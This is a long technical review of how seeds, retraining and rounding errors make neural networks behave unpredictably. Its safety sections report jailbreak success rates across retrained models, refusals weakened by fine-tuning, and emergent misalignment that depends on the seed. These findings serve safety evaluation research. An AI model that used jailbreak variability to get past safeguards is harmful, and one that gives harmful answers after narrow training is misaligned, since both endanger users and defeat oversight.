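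The learning rates at which training failed depended on the seed. With one seed, every run at a rate of 2.04 or higher diverged, while with another, the run at 1.68 diverged but the run at 2.47 trained. Farid cites Sohl-Dickstein (2024), which found that the boundary between trainable and divergent settings is fractal, meaning that the two keep alternating at ever finer scales. A grid of 56 points is too coarse to confirm this. Near the boundary, a learning rate can fail even when a lower and a higher rate both work. Farther away, the outcome was predictable, and every run with a rate below about 1.5 trained.

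### Two runs that start almost alike

Researchers can measure the sensitivity of training directly by starting two runs almost identically and giving both the same data in the same order. Herrmann and colleagues did this with networks small enough to compute the whole Hessian at every step, trained on small images of digits and clothing. The finite-time Lyapunov exponents were positive at the beginning of training and then approached zero. The distance between the two sets of weights still kept growing slowly, even after accuracy had levelled off, roughly like a random walk plus a steady drift. The exponent can approach zero while the runs are still separating because it is an average over the whole run so far, so an early burst of separation counts for less as time passes.

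Curvatures above 2/η hardly occurred in these networks, so almost all of the local stretching that drives runs apart came from negative curvature. The networks also had most to learn in the directions of negative curvature. When Herrmann and colleagues removed those directions from every update, the networks got stuck at much lower accuracy.

Two training runs can end with different weights but essentially the same solution. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested for this with a 20-layer image network. They trained it up to some point, made a copy, changed the copy slightly and finished training both with identical random choices. They then measured the loss along the straight line between the two final sets of weights. The loss barrier is the most that the loss rises above a linear interpolation between its values at the two ends. If the barrier is close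 to zero, the two networks lie in the same basin, a connected region of low loss.

Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a large barrier. Changes made only 0.5 per cent of the way through had much less effect. After the halfway point, only a very large change, about 10 per cent of the scale of the initial weights, produced a barrier. Matching the units of the two networks did not lower the barriers, so the networks had probably not just learned the same function with their units in a different order.

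Kwok and colleagues found that neither the barrier nor the distance between the weights grew exponentially, which is hard to reconcile with the exponents Herrmann and colleagues reported for early training. The two studies used networks of very different sizes, and Herrmann's exponents describe infinitesimal gaps, while Kwok's distances are between real pairs of runs. Herrmann and colleagues also found that finite gaps smaller than 0.1 behaved erratically, which they attributed to numerical error. So there is good evidence for a short period of extreme sensitivity at the start of training, but much less for a steady exponential rate that could be used to calculate a prediction horizon.

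Clear exponential growth does appear at unusually large learning rates. In *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025) trained a network with one hidden layer of 64 units on MNIST, again with full batches. At η = 10, tiny differences grew exponentially for about 30 updates. The average exponent was 0.68 per update, so the differences almost doubled each time, about as fast as in the logistic map at r = 4. The network still learned, and it reached 90 per cent test accuracy fastest at η ≈ 7.5, roughly the rate at which nearly every starting point began to show exponential separation. The result held in other small networks and tasks, but the researchers did not test random batches or changing learning rates, which most real training uses.

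Engineers can reduce the early sensitivity but have not eliminated it. In experiments by Kwok and colleagues, larger batches, wider and shallower networks, and a slower initial increase in the learning rate all helped. But combining wider, shallower networks with the slower increase still left barriers when the change came at the very start. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports that longer training does not help, since runs of 50 and 2,000 passes through the data varied about equally.

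Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks are orders of magnitude more stable during fine-tuning (further training) than randomly initialized networks are during training. But more pretraining does not always make them more stable. On two of five language tasks, the BERT model with the most pretraining had the largest barriers after fine-tuning.

### Same score, different answers

A barrier between two networks does not measure how differently they behave. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) cites D'Amour and colleagues (2022) as showing that runs with different seeds can reach nearly the same accuracy yet disagree on individual predictions and differ in measured bias. D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification, meaning that many functions fit the training data equally well and which one a run finds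 depends on chance.

Training runs can get nearly the same score on a test while getting different questions wrong. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, and every run gets 9,000 of them right and has an independent 50 per cent chance on each of the other 1,000. Average accuracy is then 95 per cent, with a standard deviation of only 0.16 percentage points between runs. But for any two runs, one will be right and the other wrong on about 500 questions.

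*On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) argues that some disagreement between training runs is unavoidable. If 70 per cent of runs label each image in a group as a cat, and 70 per cent of those images are cats, the runs must differ on that group. It also finds that accuracy over the whole population of possible inputs usually varies much less between runs than accuracy on a finite test set. A large version of BERT was an exception, with real differences in quality between runs.

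Language models show the same pattern. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models, nine of them newly trained, at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Average accuracy was consistent across seeds except in two of the fifty runs, where the loss had spiked during training. Agreement on individual answers was only moderate, at κ ≈ 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On questions with four equally popular options, two models with that level of agreement would give the same answer about 62 per cent of the time. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then fell as the models improved.

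The source of the randomness seems to matter little. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation in the final loss of 0.0076 when only the initial weights vary, 0.0072 when only the data order varies and 0.0082 when both do. If the two effects were independent and additive, varying both would give about 0.0105. Any small difference may be enough to produce most of the possible variation, which would be expected if training amplifies small differences. These estimates are rough because there were only five models per setting.

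Average scores are not always stable. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between models with 1.3 billion weights, even when only the initial weights varied. Differences can also appear only on data unlike the training data. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), six speech-recognition models that differed only in their seed had word error rates within 0.04 points of one another on recordings like those used for training, but their error rates spanned 8.57 points on another collection of recordings.

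Retraining with a new random seed can also overturn conclusions about the training method. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a system that seemed to improve steadily with more training examples, and one of the improvements was statistically significant. With three new seeds, the trend disappeared. The seed changed the results on only 6.2 per cent of the test items, but this was enough to account for every difference between the training-set sizes. The significance test had allowed for the choice of test items but not for the choice of seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was roughly twice the sampling error that researchers usually report.

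### Safety behaviour after retraining

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around the refusal. Chang and colleagues tested whether the same jailbreaks would work on a retrained model. They started from 75 pretrained models with 1 billion weights each, three for each of 25 collections of pretraining text. They gave each model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. Then they ran 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times on each of the 150 resulting models and compared the success rates prompt by prompt.

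| Comparison between two models | Only the safety-training order differs | Different pretraining seed | Different pretraining text and seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates, corrected for sampling noise | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| A prompt that works at least 9 times in 10 on one model also does so on the other | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
| A lead of 10 to 20 points for one type of attack over another is reversed | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |

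Most of the change came with the new pretraining seed, and using different text as well added little. The best of 91 attack templates was still the best in 67 per cent of cases after a new round of safety training, but in only 27 per cent after a new pretraining run. The software that labelled the responses missed many refusals, but the difference between the first two columns also appeared when two of the researchers labelled responses from four of the models by hand.

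Even repeating the same pretraining run did not reproduce the same weaknesses. Chang and colleagues pretrained one model twice more from identical initial weights, with the same data in the same order. The two new runs could differ from each other only through tiny variations in graphics processor arithmetic. After safety training, models from the three runs had an average correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for different seeds with the same text. This fits Kwok and colleagues' results on image networks. Pretraining starts from random weights, so any early difference can matter, while safety training starts from pretrained weights and is much less sensitive to the order of examples.

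The pretraining text mattered more for the average jailbreak success rate, explaining 49 per cent of the variation. The particular pretraining run explained 32 per cent, and the order of the safety training explained 19 per cent.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data are harmless, and how much it does so depends on the random seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small language models on ordinary instructions, with five seeds per setting, and measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, changing the seed moved the share from 0.73 to 0.82, though part of this difference came from random sampling of the answers. Fine-tuning made the model substantially less safe in every setting, so the direction of the effect was more predictable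 than its size.

For rarer behaviours, the seed can determine whether an effect appears. Training a model on a narrow bad example, such as writing insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 open models for this effect, using two seeds for each. It was significant with both seeds in two models and with only one seed in three others. For each of those three, a test of a single run could have given either result.

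### Carrying an evaluation over to the next checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. If a company deploys exactly the checkpoint it tested, variation between training runs does not affect the result. It becomes a problem when the company retrains or updates the model and wants to rely on the old tests.

Averages carry over best from one training run to the next, but their error bars have to include the variation between runs. In Chang and colleagues' data, a single model's average jailbreak success rate typically differed by 3.44 percentage points from the average for its pretraining text. The difference between two independently trained models then has a standard deviation of about √2 × 3.44 = 4.9 points. If a developer measures 30 per cent on one model, the next could easily score 25 or 35 per cent, even with the same text and training method. Training several models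 gives a more precise estimate of the average, but doesn't reduce how much individual models differ from it.

Lists of failures carry over less well. A developer who fixes the prompts that broke one model and then pretrains a new one has to search for weaknesses again. Many of the old prompts still work, so they remain useful, but they are no longer a good guide to which attack is worst. Findings about a model's internals may have the same problem. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) cites a case in which the internal feature with the strongest effect ranked first in only one of five runs with different seeds.

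An update to an existing model is usually safer to extrapolate from than a new pretraining run, but two models with equal test results can respond differently to the same update. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of a partly trained language model and trained each on a different kind of text for the final stage of pretraining, about 1 per cent of the total. After identical instruction training, the copies scored within about one point of each other on refusals, capability and following instructions. The researchers then trained all six on the same human-preference-style data. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 points in the copy whose final pretraining stage used ordinary web text, and by 24.0 points in the copy whose final stage used text about safety. This difference was consistent over three seeds, so it was not due to chance, but the tests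 before the update did not reveal it.

The timing of a test within a run also matters. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, a large model had learned 93 per cent of the insecure-coding task by step 8 of 40 and showed no significant misalignment, but its answers became sharply worse soon afterwards. For another large model, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A finding of no significant misalignment therefore applies only to the checkpoint tested, and a developer who continues training has to test again.

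Direct evidence on how pretraining seeds affect jailbreaks covers only models with up to 1 billion weights, far fewer than leading models have. The main obstacle is computing time. Chang and colleagues cite a study that pretrained ten models with 7 billion weights each, and each model took about 15,000 hours of graphics-processor time. The gap between models that share a pretraining run and models that don't was similar at 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion weights. It therefore shows no sign yet of disappearing with size, but this range is too narrow to show whether it persists in much larger models.

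## How sensitive a trained network is in one forward pass

After training, the weights are fixed, so a forward pass is a fixed function of its input. Anyone who has the weights can measure how much the network stretches small differences around a particular input, whereas the theory of untrained networks could only give averages over random weights.

### Measuring the stretching

For a network of L layers, the Jacobian of the whole forward pass is the product of the layers' Jacobians, J_L ··· J₂J₁. Its largest singular value σ gives the finite-time exponent, (1/L) ln σ.

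A language model's Jacobian J is usually too large to store. A text of 1,000 tokens with 4,096 numbers per token has a state of about 4.1 million numbers, so J would have about 17 trillion entries. Power iteration finds the largest singular value, σ, without storing J. It starts with a random direction v and computes Jv, the effect of a small change in that direction. It then multiplies Jv by the transpose of J, using the same kind of calculation as backpropagation in training, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats the process. Before rescaling, each round multiplies the part of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value. If the two largest singular values are 10 and 8, the part along the first direction grows 1.56 times as much as the part along the second in each round, and about 5 billion times as much over 50 rounds. The length of Jv is then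 very close to σ. No direction stretches by more than σ, so stopping too early can only underestimate it.

### Ridges along decision boundaries

Small classifiers show most clearly how sensitivity depends on the input. Storm and colleagues trained fully connected tanh networks to sort points in a plane into two classes separated by a circle. They used 40,000 points, a tenth of them for testing, and every network reached at least 98 per cent accuracy. They mapped the largest exponent over the plane. In narrow, deep networks, it was high in a ridge along the class boundary and much lower elsewhere. In the deepest networks, the direction of greatest stretching crossed the ridge at a right angle, so the network was most sensitive to the change that would move a point into the other class.

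A classifier has to be sensitive somewhere to separate nearby points with different labels. Suppose its output is −1 at one training point and +1 at another 0.01 away. The output rises by 2 over that distance, so its slope must be at least 200 somewhere on the line between the points.

This also explains why the total stretching on the ridge levelled off as Storm and colleagues added layers. The network needs only enough stretching to separate neighbouring training points on opposite sides of the boundary, and that amount depends on the data. The exponent per layer therefore falls with depth. For example, a 200-fold stretching gives an exponent of 0.66 per layer over 8 layers and 0.17 over 32.

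The ridges faded as the layers became wider, until the exponent was nearly the same at every input. A very wide network can spread its inputs over so many dimensions that the output layer alone can separate them. To check this, the researchers left the hidden layers random and trained only the output weights. The error fell as the width grew, though training the whole network still worked better. But their exponents measure sensitivity only up to the last hidden layer. The complete network's output must still change across the boundary, so in a wide network much of the slope there must come from the output weights.

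The same pattern appeared with handwritten digits. In a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 units, the exponents were small or negative for typical examples of each digit and larger between digits. Test images with higher exponents were misclassified more often. Predictions for them were also less certain when the researchers averaged over ten networks that started from different random weights. The researchers then altered an image of a 9 step by step until the network classified it as a 4. The exponent was small at first, rose near the boundary and fell again on the other side.

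A high exponent is therefore a useful sign that the network may be wrong about an input, but a low exponent is weaker evidence of safety because it describes only the input's immediate surroundings. A deliberate search may still find a boundary not far away.

### Sensitive layers, moderate networks

Farid made the corresponding measurement on two small language models from Pythia, a family whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. The state was the residual stream, the list of numbers per token that each layer reads and adds to. Farid computed the greatest stretching of each layer and of the whole stack of layers.

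Multiplying the greatest stretchings of the single layers gives only an upper limit on the greatest stretching of the stack. Suppose one layer stretches the first direction by a factor of 10 and shrinks the second to a tenth, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a greatest stretching of 10, but together they leave every difference unchanged. Farid measured how closely the layers' most stretched directions line up by dividing the logarithm of the stack's greatest stretching by the sum of the logarithms for the single layers. This ratio, the alignment, is 1 if each layer maps its most stretched direction onto the one the next layer stretches most, and it is 0 in the two-layer example.

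| Measurement, before → after training | Pythia-70M (6 layers) | Pythia-160M (12 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean exponent of the single layers | 0.75 → 2.32 | 0.59 → 2.17 |
| Exponent of the whole stack, per layer | 0.87 → about 1.15 | 0.45 → 0.58 |
| Alignment | 0.67 → 0.36 | 0.52 → 0.22 |

Training made individual layers far more sensitive but the whole stack only moderately more sensitive, because the layers became less aligned with one another. In the smaller model, the stack's exponent had settled by step 4,000 of 143,000, while the individual layers were still becoming more sensitive at the end of training.

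At 0.58 per layer, the larger model's twelve layers total 6.96, and exp(6.96) is about 1,050, so the model stretches the worst direction about a thousandfold, compared with about 220-fold before training. The smaller model also reaches about a thousandfold, with half as many layers. That would fit Storm's finding that the total stretching levels off with depth, but two models are too few to establish it. If all the larger model's layers were perfectly aligned, the total stretching would be a factor in the tens of trillions, so we can learn very little about the whole network's sensitivity by adding up the sensitivities of single layers.

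The thousandfold figure includes the growth of the residual stream, which Farid subtracts from the exponents of the single layers but not from the exponent of the stack. The rounded figures for Pythia-160M imply that the stream grew by a factor of roughly 100 to 800 between the first layer and the last, so the worst direction grew by a factor of only about 1 to 10 relative to the signal. The relative figure is probably closer to what matters for the output, because the model normalizes the stream before it calculates the logits. It could still be too low for some tokens, because normalization treats each token separately and a few extremely large values may account for most of the stream's growth.

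Farid averaged over only eight prompts, each 16 tokens long, and both models are tiny by current standards. The measurements show that aligned stretching is not inevitable, but they don't show how sensitive a large model is when it processes a long document.

### How many directions matter

The largest singular value describes only one direction. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed the full Jacobian of every layer in three much larger models, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, at 1,000 text samples. They summarized the singular values σᵢ of the whole stack by the effective rank. If pᵢ is the share of σᵢ² in the sum of all the squares, the effective rank is

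exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The effective rank equals k if the network stretches k directions equally and erases the rest. It was 6.7 for Llama's full stack of 32 layers, although the residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token, and 5.9 for Gemma's 42 layers. Training caused most of this concentration in a few directions, at least in OLMo, where the effective rank was about 326 with random weights and about 42 at the end of pretraining.

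A low effective rank means that a few directions grow far more than the rest. For example, a matrix that stretches one direction by 1,000 and leaves the other 4,095 unchanged has an effective rank of about 1.06, even though every direction survives. The measure therefore does not establish Fernando and Guitchounts's conclusion that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 directions survive the whole stack.

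Because of this concentration, random tests understate how sensitive the network can be. Suppose that a network stretches seven of 4,096 directions by 1,000 and leaves the rest unchanged. A random small change lies almost entirely in the unchanged directions and grows only about 41-fold. Someone who tried many random changes would get consistent results and a good estimate of the typical effect, but would underestimate the worst case by a factor of about 24. Statistical predictability within a single forward pass therefore doesn't guarantee worst-case predictability.

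Eigenvalues can also understate the most a matrix can stretch a difference. They describe how the matrix scales directions that it maps onto themselves. If those directions are not at right angles, the matrix is non-normal and can stretch a difference even when all its eigenvalues are small. The matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has no eigenvalue above 0.5, yet it stretches one direction about tenfold in the first step. If the matrix is applied repeatedly, a difference in that direction is still about ten times its original size after two steps, and falls to about a fifth of its original size after ten. A forward pass is short enough for such temporary growth to reach the output.

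In Llama, the early layers were strongly non-normal and the later ones much less so. Removing the non-normal part from a linearized version of the model, while keeping the eigenvalues the same, raised the effective rank of the stack from 7.1 to 45.4. Much of the concentration therefore came from how the layers mix directions, which cannot be seen from the eigenvalues alone.

Results from the three larger models support part of Farid's account of alignment. The directions that one layer stretched most overlapped with the next layer's most sensitive input directions about as little as random directions would. But in OLMo this was already largely true before training, whereas Farid's ratio fell during training. Farid's ratio uses only the sizes of the largest stretches, while the overlap covers the 64 leading directions. *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in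 LLMs* (2024) compares the leading directions of different layers after removing the residual connection, and links their agreement to how well models generalize. Layers could have matching leading directions in that sense even if the directions one layer stretches most are not the ones the next layer is most sensitive to.

For the larger models, Fernando and Guitchounts kept the calculation manageable by passing the last token through each layer as if it were the only token in the text. All the attention weight then falls on that token, so the results leave out any sensitivity that comes from attention shifting between tokens.

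### What each component contributes

A transformer layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, a small fully connected network that processes each token separately. In most current models, normalization comes before each block, and each block has a residual connection. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, measured these components separately in a trained reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights, and got qualitatively the same results in another with 3.8 billion.

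The feed-forward blocks amplified differences. Their maximum stretching factor was above 1 in every layer. The mean squared stretching factor over all directions was also above 1 except in the first few layers, and it rose towards the end of the network.

A small change in the input to attention can alter either the information that attention averages or the weights in that average. If the weights stay fixed, the change in the output at any token is at most the largest change in the input, multiplied by a constant set by the trained matrices. The output can change by more if the weights shift, because the model starts drawing on different tokens. This second effect disappears only when attention puts all its weight on one token. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, attention was spread fairly widely, with 40 to 80 per cent of the maximum entropy, so shifting weights remained a source of sensitivity.

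The greatest stretching of the attention blocks was above 1 in every layer and grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. Such growth could arise if all N tokens attend to the same early token, because a change in that token then appears N times and the combined change is √N times as long. At this rate, a 1,600-token text would have ten times the greatest stretching of a 16-token text, so Farid's short prompts may understate the sensitivity of long ones. But the measurement covers attention blocks alone, and normalization may cancel much of the effect. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (Tomihari and Karakida, 2025) found that adding normalization to untrained attention layers made the greatest stretching almost independent of the number of tokens.

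Normalization works against the growth of a difference. It divides the numbers for a token by their typical size S, and it removes the part of the difference that only scales all the numbers up or down together. If earlier layers have enlarged the residual stream until S is 10, the division shrinks a difference tenfold before the next block receives it. The division shrinks differences only when S is above 1, and enlarges them when S is below 1.

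The residual connection bypasses both the normalization and the block, so the original difference stays in the stream, and the parts that normalization removes from the block's input remain available to later layers.

To see the combined effect, Jaca and colleagues slightly displaced one token's starting numbers and followed the difference through all the layers. It grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same through the middle and shrank in the last ones. In the middle layers, doubling the initial displacement doubled the difference, as the Jacobian predicts, except when the displacement was so small that rounding errors hid its effect. An exponent averaged over the whole pass would not show this rise and fall.

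### Looped transformers

A looped transformer runs the same group of layers several times before it produces a token. This makes it a true iterated map, unlike an ordinary transformer. Engineers can run it for more loops than in training, so its long-run behaviour matters in practice.

The first design choice is whether the model receives the input only once or again at every loop. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) calls models that receive it at every loop recall networks. If a network receives the input only once and every starting state leads to the same resting point, its state eventually stops depending on the input. A recall network can settle just as reliably and still give different answers to different inputs, because each input has its own resting point.

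Close to a resting point, the Jacobian is almost the same in every loop, so its eigenvalues determine whether small differences last. The differences eventually shrink towards zero if the spectral radius, the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue, is below 1. This check has to cover the whole model, not just its linear part. *Parcae* (2026) shows that adding the input to the state at each loop, a common design, gives a linear part whose eigenvalues are all exactly 1. Whether differences grow then depends entirely on the attention and feed-forward blocks.

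*Lyapunov Spectral Analysis of Loop Transformer Dynamics* reports that one trained language model, Ouro-1.4B, is mildly chaotic, while another, Huginn-0125, converges in every direction. In both models, some parts stretch differences strongly and others shrink them almost as strongly. This balance involves 25 blocks and normalization steps in Ouro but depends on just two components in Huginn, the one that feeds in the input and the first block after it. Measurements at eight checkpoints showed that Huginn's convergence appeared early in training and lasted.

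*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) found that tokens in the same text settled after different numbers of loops in Huginn, and that their position in the text had little to do with it. It counted a token as settled when its state changed by less than 2 per cent in every later loop.

Stability affects whether extra loops help. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that Ouro's layers kept drifting from their usual behaviour when the model ran for more loops than in training, and that more stable models seemed to make better use of the extra computation. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* reports that accuracy often peaks and then collapses as the number of loops grows. To prevent this, it penalizes a large spectral radius during training, so that the state moves towards a stable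 resting point.

Networks can differ in these ways and still get the same test score. Kim (2026), in *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, trained small looped networks to decide whether a number was positive or negative, and to remember the decision after the number disappeared. At one training setting, ten networks with different starting weights all reached 100 per cent accuracy. Kim then tracked the resting point for the wrong decision while increasing the evidence against it. In five networks, the resting point vanished at a threshold. In one, it became unstable, and the state circled it before escaping at a higher level of evidence. In another, it stayed stable throughout the range tested. The other three had no second resting point to begin with.

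In networks whose resting point vanishes, the number of loops needed to escape from the wrong decision grows as 1/√ε, where ε is the distance above the threshold, so a problem 100 times closer to the threshold takes ten times as many loops. When the problems are spread evenly above the threshold, the share still unsolved after N loops falls as 1/N². In one comparison, the predicted share was 1 per cent, and the measured shares in seven networks were between 0.7 and 1.1 per cent. The formula did not apply to the network whose state circled. Every network scored 100 per cent, so a developer could not have told from the scores alone which ones would follow the formula.

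### Do trained networks sit at the edge of chaos?

Researchers often suggest that training moves networks to the edge of chaos, or that good networks are found there. The direct evidence comes from quite different systems.

| Source | Trained network | Largest exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Storm and colleagues | Tanh classifier with 8 hidden layers | Spread around zero across inputs |
| Tomihari and Karakida | Looped attention models | About +0.1 per loop in accurate models |
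| Farid | Pythia-160M | 0.58 per layer, including growth of the signal |
| *Lyapunov Spectral Analysis of Loop Transformer Dynamics* | Ouro-1.4B | Slightly positive |
| *Lyapunov Spectral Analysis of Loop Transformer Dynamics* | Huginn-0125 | Negative |

The best support comes from Tomihari and Karakida, who trained looped attention models to solve Sudoku puzzles, varying the size of the weights and of each update to the state. Only models with exponents near zero reached high accuracy. Models built to settle steadily towards a resting point had negative exponents and were less accurate. The most accurate models were slightly chaotic, so nearby starting states moved apart. With an exponent of 0.1 per loop, a difference grows about fivefold over the 16 loops used in training. The researchers found similar exponents in image classification and language modelling.

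The accurate models all had normalization, which brings the exponent close to zero and may improve accuracy for other reasons, so this does not show that being near the edge made them accurate. In a more direct test, adding a penalty that pushed the largest singular value of each weight matrix towards 1 raised accuracy. That is evidence that controlling the stretching helps, though the penalty acts on the weights, not on the exponent itself. The models also lacked feed-forward blocks, information about token positions, and the masking that stops a language model from using later tokens.

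Training often keeps the total stretching moderate, but the evidence does not support a universal move to criticality. Huginn is a counterexample, since it is a working language model that converges in every direction. Whether Pythia is near criticality depends on the definition, because its exponent of 0.58 is well above zero but falls to about 0.1 after the rough correction for the growth of the signal. The edge of chaos for untrained networks was a different condition again, because the growth factor χ₁ concerns an average direction, while all the exponents in the table concern the worst one.

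Even in the networks whose exponents concentrate most clearly around zero, sensitivity still varies widely around the average from input to input. Storm and colleagues trained 8-layer networks from small, medium and large initial weights, and in all three cases the distribution of exponents moved until it centred on zero. They explain this by saying that the network builds ridges, which need high exponents near the boundaries and low ones elsewhere.

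Suppose the exponents in a 16-layer network follow a bell curve across inputs, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. An input two standard deviations above the mean has an exponent of 0.4, so the network stretches its worst direction by exp(16 × 0.4), or about 600. At an input two standard deviations below the mean, even the worst direction shrinks by the same factor. The average stretching factor is about 167, even though the average exponent is zero, because a few very sensitive inputs dominate the average. Anyone who needs to know how sensitive the network is at a particular input therefore has to measure it there.

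Even a measurement at the right input covers only tiny changes, such as rounding errors. If someone replaces a word, the new text may lie beyond a ridge that the exponent at the old text does not reveal. A tester can find the effect of a particular replacement by running the network on both texts, which takes two forward passes instead of the roughly one hundred derivative calculations in 50 rounds of power iteration.

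## How rounding errors change generated text

With greedy decoding, a model should write the same text every time it gets the same prompt, but on real servers it often does not. Computers round the results of their arithmetic, and the rounding can differ slightly between runs. Most of these differences do not affect the text, but occasionally one changes a token, and the model then continues from a different text.

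### From a rounded sum to a shifted logit

Computers store fractions in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant binary digits. Language models usually run in one of two 16-bit formats, BF16 or FP16. The 32-bit format FP32 is more precise but takes twice the memory. Just above 1, the numbers each format can store are about 0.0078 apart in BF16, 0.001 in FP16 and 0.0000001 in FP32. The computer rounds anything in between to the nearest one.

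Because of this rounding, the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In FP32, both orders give the same result. A short script in Thinking Machines' post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals.

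A graphics processor adds up thousands of products for every unit in a layer. It splits the work among many processing cores and may also split a single sum, combining the partial results at the end. How it does this depends on the type and number of processors and on the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together.

When the hardware stays the same, the order of addition probably changes because the batch size on a busy server varies with how many other people are sending requests. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits the sums more finely to keep them busy. Thinking Machines tested this explanation by replacing the standard routines with ones that add in the same order at every batch size. A prompt that had produced many different texts then produced the same text 1,000 times in a row, which is strong evidence that batch size was the cause.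 Yuan and colleagues instead attribute the changes to parallel cores, which may finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines rejects this explanation because a language model's forward pass normally contains no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same processor also gives the same answer to the last bit.

The remaining layers amplify some of the differences caused by rounding and shrink others. A matrix then turns the final hidden state, the list of numbers the network has computed for the latest token, into logits. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared BF16 and FP16 runs of the same models and estimated the typical shift at about 0.026 per logit.

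### When a shifted logit changes the token

A shift of 0.026 matters only if two candidates are almost level. Suppose the leading token has logit z₁ and the runner-up has z₂, so the logit margin is m = z₁ − z₂. If rounding adds e₁ to the leader's logit and e₂ to the runner-up's, the runner-up overtakes when

e₂ − e₁ > m.

An error that raises both logits equally cancels out. If the errors e₁ and e₂ are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.026, their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.037. The order of the two logits would then flip about 39 per cent of the time at a margin of 0.01, about 0.3 per cent of the time at a margin of 0.1, and practically never at a margin of 1.

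Du and colleagues checked the condition on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, using 100 grade-school maths problems. The BF16 and FP16 texts differed on 59 of them. At the first differing token, the margin was exactly zero in 30 of the 59 cases. They report a median of about 0.00001, although it should be zero if 30 of the 59 margins were zero. Either way, the top two tokens were practically tied. At comparable positions in texts that agreed, the median margin was 5.9, which makes the leading token about 365 times as probable as the runner-up at a sampling temperature of 1. The errors accumulated over the model's 22 layers were no larger at steps where the token flipped than at steps where it didn't, so the flips came from small margins rather than unusually large errors.

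Exact ties between logits are common in BF16 because its numbers are widely spaced. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so if two tokens have logits of 20.03 and 20.05, both round to 20 and the software breaks the tie by some fixed rule. FP16 numbers in that range are about 0.016 apart, so the same logits round to 20.031 and 20.047, and the second token keeps the higher logit.

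In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, a single rounding step was probably enough to make two BF16 runs choose different words. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In the other, "have" led by 46.65 per cent to 46.64. The natural logarithm of the ratio between the first two probabilities is 0.125, exactly one BF16 step, while the probabilities in the second run differ only in the last digit.

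### How soon two texts part

After a flip, the new token joins the context, and the model computes everything that follows from a different text. The position of this first difference is the first-divergence step. If every token has the same chance h of flipping, two runs are still identical after n tokens with probability

(1 − h)ⁿ ≈ exp(−hn).

If two identical answers have a probability h = 0.001 of diverging at each token, about 37 per cent of pairs are still identical after 1,000 tokens, but only about 0.005 per cent are after 10,000. Half have diverged by token 693.

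h varies enormously from token to token. The probability that no token flips is the product of 1 − hₜ over all positions t, so a single tie with an even chance of flipping lowers it as much as 693 ordinary tokens with an h of 0.001. In Du and colleagues' tests, the margin was below 0.001 at roughly 1 per cent of the steps. If one in ten of those steps flipped, the average h would be about 0.001.

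Thinking Machines measured the effect on a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. The team asked it about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with greedy decoding and 1,000 tokens per answer, and got 80 different texts. All began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at token 103, where 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The most common complete text appeared 78 times.

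These counts give a rough estimate of h. With 80 different texts, the chance that two randomly chosen runs match is at least 1 in 80 and at most 7.8 per cent, the share of the most common text. Over 1,000 tokens, these bounds give an average h between 0.0026 and 0.0044. The estimate covers one prompt on one server, and another prompt might have had no close decisions.

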